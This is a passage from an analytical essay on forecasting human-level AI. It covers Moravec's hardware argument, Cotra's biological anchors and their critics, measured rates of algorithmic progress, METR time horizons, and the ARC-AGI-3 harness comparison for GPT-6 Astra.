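But computing power doesn't supply the other two ingredients. Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people still put a lot of thought into designing networks and choosing their training data. For example, the designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Modern language models learn largely from text that people wrote for other reasons. Cheap computers helped to put that text online, but suitable data may not exist for every skill. Sutton's examples are also successes, mostly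 on problems with a clear right answer or a winner. It is harder for a program to learn a job such as managing a hospital through a million practice runs.

### What evolution's success proves

Moravec also argued that the search can't be impossibly long, because evolution has already completed it without foresight. He estimated that natural intelligence took at most 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including failures. Engineers can plan, copy good ideas from one design to another and test for intelligence directly, whereas evolution favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants. He therefore expected engineers to succeed with a feasible amount of trial and error.

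Moravec's figure of 10¹⁸ is probably far too low if every animal counts as an experiment. According to Epoch AI's summary of a later estimate, an average of about 10²¹ creatures with neurons are alive at any one time, mostly tiny ones such as nematode worms. That is a thousand times Moravec's total for all of history, though he may have meant to count only larger animals or our own ancestors.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a deeper problem with using our own existence as evidence in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Everyone who wonders how likely intelligence was to evolve will live on a planet where it did, and will be tempted to conclude that it was likely. We would find that intelligence had evolved here whether that was nearly certain or extraordinarily improbable. The number of experiments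 on Earth might therefore be a tiny fraction of the number that a search usually needs.

Other clever animals provide some evidence that avoids this problem. Crows and octopuses aren't our ancestors, so we would still be here to ask the question even if they had never learned to solve problems. Their abilities suggest that evolution can produce moderately clever brains fairly readily once animals have nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about the step to language and science, which only our lineage has taken. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this kind of evidence and the timing of evolution can together answer the objection partly or completely, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

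Even a complete answer would give us only a very loose upper limit on how long the search would take. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals competing in a real environment. An engineer repeating the process on a computer would have to simulate the environment as well as the brains.

### The size of the genome

Kurzweil offered a different reason to think the search is feasible. The human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair can hold two bits, for a total of roughly 800 million bytes. Because much of the sequence is repetitive, Kurzweil estimated that it could be compressed to about 23 million bytes. He argued that the initial design of the brain must fit within those 23 million bytes and is therefore no more complicated than software that people already write.

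The biologist P. Z. Myers replied in 2010 that the genome is not a blueprint of the brain. Genes specify proteins, and the brain results from how those proteins fold, interact with one another and respond to their surroundings in a growing embryo. An engineer who could read the whole genome would still need to understand the chemistry of development to know what it builds. The genome can be short because it relies on this chemistry without describing it.

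Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He was using the genome's size as an upper limit on how much information the design contains. That is a reasonable argument against the claim that human engineers could never handle the brain's complexity, but the limit applies only to the brain before it has learned anything.

The genome argument is much weaker evidence that someone will find the program. A password of forty random characters fits on one line, but no computer could guess it, because a wrong guess gives no clue about how close it was.

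### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to turn these arguments into a forecast with dates. Her draft report estimates when an AI developer will be able to afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone differs from cognitive parity, but a machine that could do most human intellectual work would probably reach both.

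Cotra first estimated how much total computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the answer, so she used several quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors, as guides. The simplest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The largest is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved.

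Her three neural-network anchors are more complicated. They start with a model that does about as much computing as a brain to process the amount of information a person takes in each second. Cotra called this a subjective second. Larger networks have more adjustable numbers and need more training examples. The examples also differ in length, because some tasks give feedback much later than others. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, while a model that runs a business might need years. The total computation is

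training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training takes 10³⁰ FLOP if each example lasts ten seconds, and 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasts a million seconds, or about twelve days.

The genome anchor instead assumes a network that has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but whose training examples each last for years. The table gives Cotra's median estimates and the weight she placed on each anchor, as Epoch AI reports them. The last column shows how long the Colossus 2 data centre would need for the same computation at a third of its peak of 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second.

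| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 4 months |
| Neural network, examples up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 3,300 years |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 33,000 years |
| Neural network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1 million years |
| Neural network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 330 million years |
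| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 3 trillion years |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

She then estimated when someone could afford these amounts of computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these rates multiply the effective computation a developer can buy by about 2.5 a year, and she expected faster growth before 2025.

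Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports that Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Unlike Moravec, she included the computation needed to find the program by training as well as to run it, which helps to explain why her forecast was later than the dates earlier forecasts gave for sufficient hardware.

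### The lifetime anchor worked through

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds. With Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, growing up takes

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Google's language model PaLM passed this total in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Grok 4's figure exceeds even the top of Carlsmith's range for a lifetime, 10²⁶.

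PaLM could not do everything that an educated adult can. So a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with just any method, at least if 10¹⁵ is roughly right for the brain. Cotra had expected this and set her median for the lifetime anchor 10,000 times higher than the simple product, partly because engineers' first attempts are usually less efficient than nature's designs. She also thought that if the simple product were enough, developers could already have afforded such a valuable result and would probably have produced it.

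A child also has advantages that the product leaves out. Evolution has already shaped the brain before it starts to learn, and people learn from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 32 years would take in about 350 million words, and PaLM trained on more than a thousand times as many. Two learners can therefore use similar amounts of computation and learn in very different ways.

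### An anchor or a bound?

Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of forecasts based on biology, thinks this difference invalidates the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he argues that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is clearly absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we don't know the details.

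In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they don't know the other two. Since knowledge mostly accumulates, he expects any estimate of the computing needed to be too high if it's based on today's methods, sometimes enormously.

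Yudkowsky also challenges Cotra's view that better algorithms steadily reduce the amount of computing needed. On her assumptions, algorithms became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone using the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have done so. Christiano found the same difficulty with chess, where the old program could not use enough computing to reach the modern standard.

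The dialogue is less fair to Moravec. Yudkowsky has him predict human-level AI for about 2010, but commenters pointed out that in his 1988 book Moravec expected only the hardware by then, in a supercomputer. One quoted a passage in which Moravec put human equivalence forty years away, around 2028.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the criticism but thinks the forecast is still useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says that transformative AI will almost certainly not come from the brute-force training that Cotra describes. But he thinks that by the time developers can afford a brute-force method that works, they will probably have built transformative AI, with that method or a cheaper one. The anchors therefore suggest a date by which it would be surprising if nobody had succeeded. He put the probability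 of transformative AI at at least 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

This reply does not require brains and computers to use computation in the same way. If Yudkowsky is right that engineers will find a method that needs much less computation, AI will arrive before the bound. But the bound holds only if at least one method would work with the stated amount of computation, and Karnofsky concedes that there might not be one. Developers may be unable to create suitable training data for some important tasks, or trial and error may never be enough to learn them. He is betting that several decades of cheap computing and strong commercial incentives would overcome such obstacles, which is close to what Moravec believed in 1998.

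The bound also assumes that hardware keeps improving. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a complaint by the blogger Nostalgebraist that Cotra's model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of chips, will continue. If computing becomes cheap enough to repeat all of evolution, the model will of course predict AI eventually. A limit on hardware would weaken the case for both discovery and the crossing premise.

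### How the forecast has done

By 2026, Cotra's general approach had held up better than her predicted date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) credits her with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs in enormous data centres. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were also close. But Alexander thinks that a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and notes that Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

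Alexander measures the error in Cotra's forecast in effective compute, which is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to him, she forecast that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in computing and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is confusing that 3.6 is both the forecast for effective compute and the actual growth in computing, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply a forecast of only about 2.5. But her main error is clear, since she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year and they improved by about 200 percent.

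Over such a large gap, small differences in yearly growth can shift the forecast date by years. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Alexander says the target is about twelve factors of ten away, which would put it at 10³⁵ FLOP. At 3.6-fold yearly growth, each factor of ten takes 1.8 years, so closing the gap takes about 22 years and ends in the early 2040s. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes less than 12 years and ends in the early 2030s. Alexander reports that John Crox got a date of 2030 by putting the newer growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model.

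The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had expected. Alexander finds that the forecast hardly changes if you keep only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. He also thinks no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has replaced deep learning, although Yudkowsky was right to expect a date before 2050.

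So far, Cotra's model can be tested only on how fast its inputs grow, which doesn't confirm that its anchors are in the right place. Testing the 10³⁵ target would require someone to reach it, or to build transformative AI with less compute. The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, and it depends on growth continuing at a rate that would increase effective compute more than ten-thousandfold in four years.

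### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained several image classifiers and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. A model from 2019 needed about 1/44 as much computing as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, and she expected progress on broader abilities to be harder. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it caused only part of the error, because even a halving time of 16 months is an improvement of about 70 percent a year, far below 200 percent. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become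 an easy task with few gains left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had many gains to find.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three more recent estimates for language models, which the table converts to the same units.

| Source | Estimate as given | Halving time | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training computation halves every 8 months | 8 months | 2.8 times |
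| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | About 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 3 times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | Perhaps 4 times a year | 6 months | 4 times |

These similar estimates don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figure is for training. Gundlach and colleagues worked from the falling price of using models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and Amodei described his number as a guess. Epoch AI's margin of error is also wide, with the computing needed halving every 5 to 14 months or so, which is a yearly saving of between 5.3 and 1.8 times. Over a decade, the savings at those two rates would differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. Epoch AI also attributes part of the threefold yearly saving to better training data rather than to algorithms in the strict sense.

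A single rate may also be misleading because some improvements help more in larger training runs. In a second 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested many improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain that earlier researchers had estimated. Most of the rest seemed to come from these scale-dependent improvements, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer saves little computation at the scale of a university experiment but a great deal at the scale of a frontier model.

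This supports a version of Moravec's claim in which hardware and software improve each other. Large computers make some algorithms worth using, and those algorithms make it worth building larger computers. It also means that if hardware growth slows, forecasters can't confidently multiply the two growth rates, because algorithmic progress might slow too.

If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, the total gain was about 700-fold. Colossus 2 would then need between four and five years for the shortest neural-network anchor, instead of 3,300, but still more than a thousand years for the middle one. However, researchers calculate these rates by comparing systems that can reach the same score. If human cognition includes some ability that no current method can learn at any scale, we can't use these rates to predict when someone will find a method that can.

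## What machines with brain-scale hardware have done so far

In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first computer to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. Its owners used it mainly to simulate ageing nuclear weapons, and it produced nothing like a mind. In the 2020s, AI companies bought far more computing capacity and used it to train and run general-purpose models, so the decade is a rough test of the argument from hardware.

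Moravec thought a shortage of capacity had held AI back, so he would have expected machines to gain many abilities once capacity became plentiful. Duch thought machines also lacked the right structure. On his view, extra capacity should have helped only where the design suited the problem, and a better design should sometimes have helped without extra capacity. Both predictions have partly come true. It is hard to say which was more accurate, because developers changed the hardware, algorithms and training data all at once.

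### Longer tasks and harder problems

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times their successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

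In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew sixty-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. METR later corrected an error that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, but the correction hardly changes the trend.

The original paper attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. A small gain in reliability can lengthen the horizon a great deal. If a task is a chain of steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of finishing about 690. A tenfold longer horizon therefore doesn't imply a mind ten times as powerful.

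The longest measurements are the least certain. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until autumn 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in spring 2026, had already reached that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about fifteen months of progress.

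Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

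Mathematics scores have risen even faster. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned, the best model solved about 5 percent in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. But the errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the old problems had been unanswerable, a perfect mathematician could still have scored 58 percent.

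ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model scored 0.5 percent at the release, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, the capacity of the largest AI data centre would have almost doubled in those six months.

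### How much of the progress came from hardware

Faster hardware raised these scores indirectly, by letting developers train larger models for longer and letting the models do more computing before answering. GPT-4 would give much the same answers on Colossus 2 as it gave in 2023, only sooner.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies only two sharp changes in the pace of AI. Training runs started to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons started to grow faster around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering. Both changes involved more computing, which supports Moravec's argument. But the second also required developers to train models to reason usefully, since extra time helps little if the reasoning is aimless.

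The essay's figures show training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about 54 percent of the combined growth (log 3.6 ÷ (log 3.6 + log 3)). The split is somewhat artificial, because some of the best algorithms bring gains only on large machines.

Progress has also been uneven in a way that capacity alone doesn't explain. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI ability and found that progress had accelerated on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

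The newest evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that by October its models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, and very tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to researchers' use of AI.

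If METR is right, hardware still contributed indirectly, since AI assistants run on computers. But outsiders can't properly check the result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR also conceded that its measure covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

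### One model under two harnesses

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closer to a controlled experiment. ARC Prize tested the same model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model receives at each step. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it selected. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed, also preserved the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to fit in its working memory.

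The best-known comparison is between 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, but those runs also differed in reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same reasoning effort and gives the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
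|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 60 percentage points and was always cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. On runs that succeeded under both harnesses, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The better result therefore took less computing, as Duch would have predicted.

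OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed. OpenAI wanted its model to look good, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the general point.

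The two harnesses differed in organisation, meaning what they kept and when the model could see it. A defender of capacity could argue that the adapter mainly gave Astra more usable memory, which is part of capacity. A person who forgot her train of thought after every move would also do badly. But both harnesses could use the same machines, which had plenty of storage.

Replacing Sol with Astra made a bigger difference than replacing Astra's harness, the software around the model. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. News reports often compared Sol's 7.8 percent with the 99.9 percent Astra scored in the other harness, which combines the effects of changing the model and the harness.

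### More ability from less computing

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It attributed this to OpenAI putting less effort into making the underlying model larger and more into the later stage of training, where reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason.

This is evidence that a better training method can make up for less training compute, but Epoch AI had to infer the compute totals because OpenAI did not publish them. An estimate for the final training also leaves out the experiments OpenAI used to develop its method. And GPT-5 often reasons for longer before it answers, so some of the computing moved from training to running the model. Epoch AI still expected developers to do larger training runs, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than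 GPT-4.5.

The cost of running a model provides a more direct comparison with the brain. For each token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter, meaning every adjustable number that it uses for that token. A model with 49 billion active parameters therefore needs

2 × 49 billion ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP per token

The model needs about 10¹² FLOP/s to generate ten tokens per second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 450 words a minute, three times as fast as most people talk. That computing rate is a thousandth of Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain and a tenth of the low end of his plausible range.

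If such a model wrote a report as well as a person, then writing that report did not require hardware as powerful as the brain. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, the program would be about a thousand times as efficient as the brain at this task. But the writer's brain also keeps her upright, recognises her surroundings and stores memories while she works, so this comparison counts the whole brain even though the task uses only part of it. The brain estimate could also be too high.

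Reasoning adds to the model's computation but doesn't close the gap. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is the middle estimate for one second of brain activity. Memory is a tighter limit. At one byte each, the active parameters alone take up 49 gigabytes, more than an RTX 5090 graphics card can hold, and many models have several times as many parameters that are inactive at any given moment. The example also leaves out training, which takes far more computation than any one conversation.

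### Where people are still ahead

Robots have improved, but the best recent results come from narrow jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, or about 40 failures per 1,000 parts. Factories also have good lighting and familiar objects, whereas a care worker has to dress people who move and get tired, in unfamiliar homes.

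People also learn language from far less text than models do, by a factor of a thousand or more in PaLM's case. The gap is smaller when a trained model learns something new, such as a game. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, which ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, quoted by OpenAI, described as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it won't remember the game in a later session unless the harness keeps a record.

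Long projects are harder to assess because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that almost none of them penalize mistakes or involve other people, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of humans. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do an ordinary day of a professional's work. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

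Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. In those records, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart using general test scores give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people new to each task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold difference. The OpenAI figure is only approximate because Naam adjusted it upward to account for vague or impossible requests.

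These records show that a horizon of many hours on METR's chart doesn't mean a model can do many hours of dependable office work. They don't show that the models failed to improve, because researchers may give a better model harder tasks, which would keep its success rate down.

METR has also compared the value for money of people and AI models in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models started from an already well-optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and two older models made no real gain. Models were good value on small budgets, but people did better as the budget grew. Stronger models have appeared since, so this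 result may be out of date.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

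### How the flood has risen

Moravec predicted when machines would acquire human abilities and in what order. Arithmetic would come first, then chess and theorem proving, and last locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, where people are strongest because those skills mattered for survival over a long stretch of evolution. He wrote in 1998 that machines had already displaced human calculators and record clerks and had reached chess and theorem proving.

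Much of Moravec's forecast has held up well. Machines now beat every human chess player and solve research-level mathematics problems, but they still have trouble with physical work that most teenagers can do. Moravec expected that machines might not match the hardest human skills until the 2040s, so today's clumsy robots are consistent with his forecast.

Conversation fits Moravec's landscape less well. He put social interaction on the peaks alongside walking, yet chatbots could hold fluent conversations well before robots could tidy an ordinary kitchen. One could argue that typing to someone is only a small part of social life, which also involves reading faces and keeping promises for years. Language also evolved much later than walking, so by his reasoning he should have put it on lower ground.

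The results on judgement are a bigger problem for his map. Designing AI tests and scoring philosophical arguments are as recent in evolutionary terms as programming, so if evolutionary age determined the order, models should be equally good at all three. The ease of checking answers explains the difference better. A computer can check immediately whether a program runs or a chess game ends in checkmate, but experts may argue for years about whether a research direction was good. This also helps to explain the robots' results, because physical practice is slow and mistakes break things.

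The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If machines acquire abilities in order of evolutionary age as computers improve, hardware growth gives a rough timetable. If the order depends on how easily developers can provide examples and feedback, more hardware will help only as fast as developers find ways to train the remaining skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some support to each. It examined areas including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends but very different starting levels.

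### Scale or design

People who credit scale for AI's progress point out that AI has needed no fundamentally new design since 2020. Developers still train large neural networks on large amounts of data, and the networks have gone from writing plausible paragraphs to solving problems that most mathematicians cannot solve. Critics have repeatedly named tasks that such networks could not do, and later networks have done them. For example, the designers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark chose games that a model could not solve from memory, but the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent within six months.

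On this view, the remaining weaknesses are mostly in areas where developers have provided the least training. The harness results are also weak evidence against scale. If letting a model remember its own reasoning fixes most of its failures, the model lacked only a small feature, which engineers found quickly. Developers could also give much more computing power to models that write text at 10¹² FLOP/s.

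The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, thinks more text can't supply everything that language models lack. He estimates that a child's eyes take in 2 million bytes per second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes over the 16,000 hours she has been awake by the age of four. That is roughly as much data as a large language model gets from nearly all the useful public text. Yet the child can clear a table, while no robot can do so reliably in an unfamiliar house. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn a model of the physical world from video and other senses and use it to plan. The model would predict what matters in a scene instead of every pixel. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still didn't expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence.

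LeCun's criticism is of how language models are designed, not of neural networks or large computers. Even if he is right, hardware could still be essential, because a system that learned from video might need even more capacity than a language model. His argument would be weaker if language models that also train on images and robot data could do physical work well.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different objection, which is that today's models still fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. In experiments published in 1998, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0. When he gave them numbers ending in 1, they got the last digit wrong. A person sees immediately that the rule is to copy everything, but each part of the network had learned only from the digits it received. Marcus wants developers to combine networks with explicit symbols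 and rules, as in algebra or a computer program. In September 2026, he disputed claims that Astra has general intelligence.

Both sides can find support in Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This is close to what Marcus said intelligent machines would need. But people who credit scale would have predicted that nobody had to build a separate system of rules into the network, and nobody did.

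A company could test the two views more cleanly by keeping one design and its data fixed, training it with ten times as much computing, and measuring whether judgement and physical skill improved as much as mathematical ability. Companies have little commercial reason to run this test, because they would have to hold back every other improvement.
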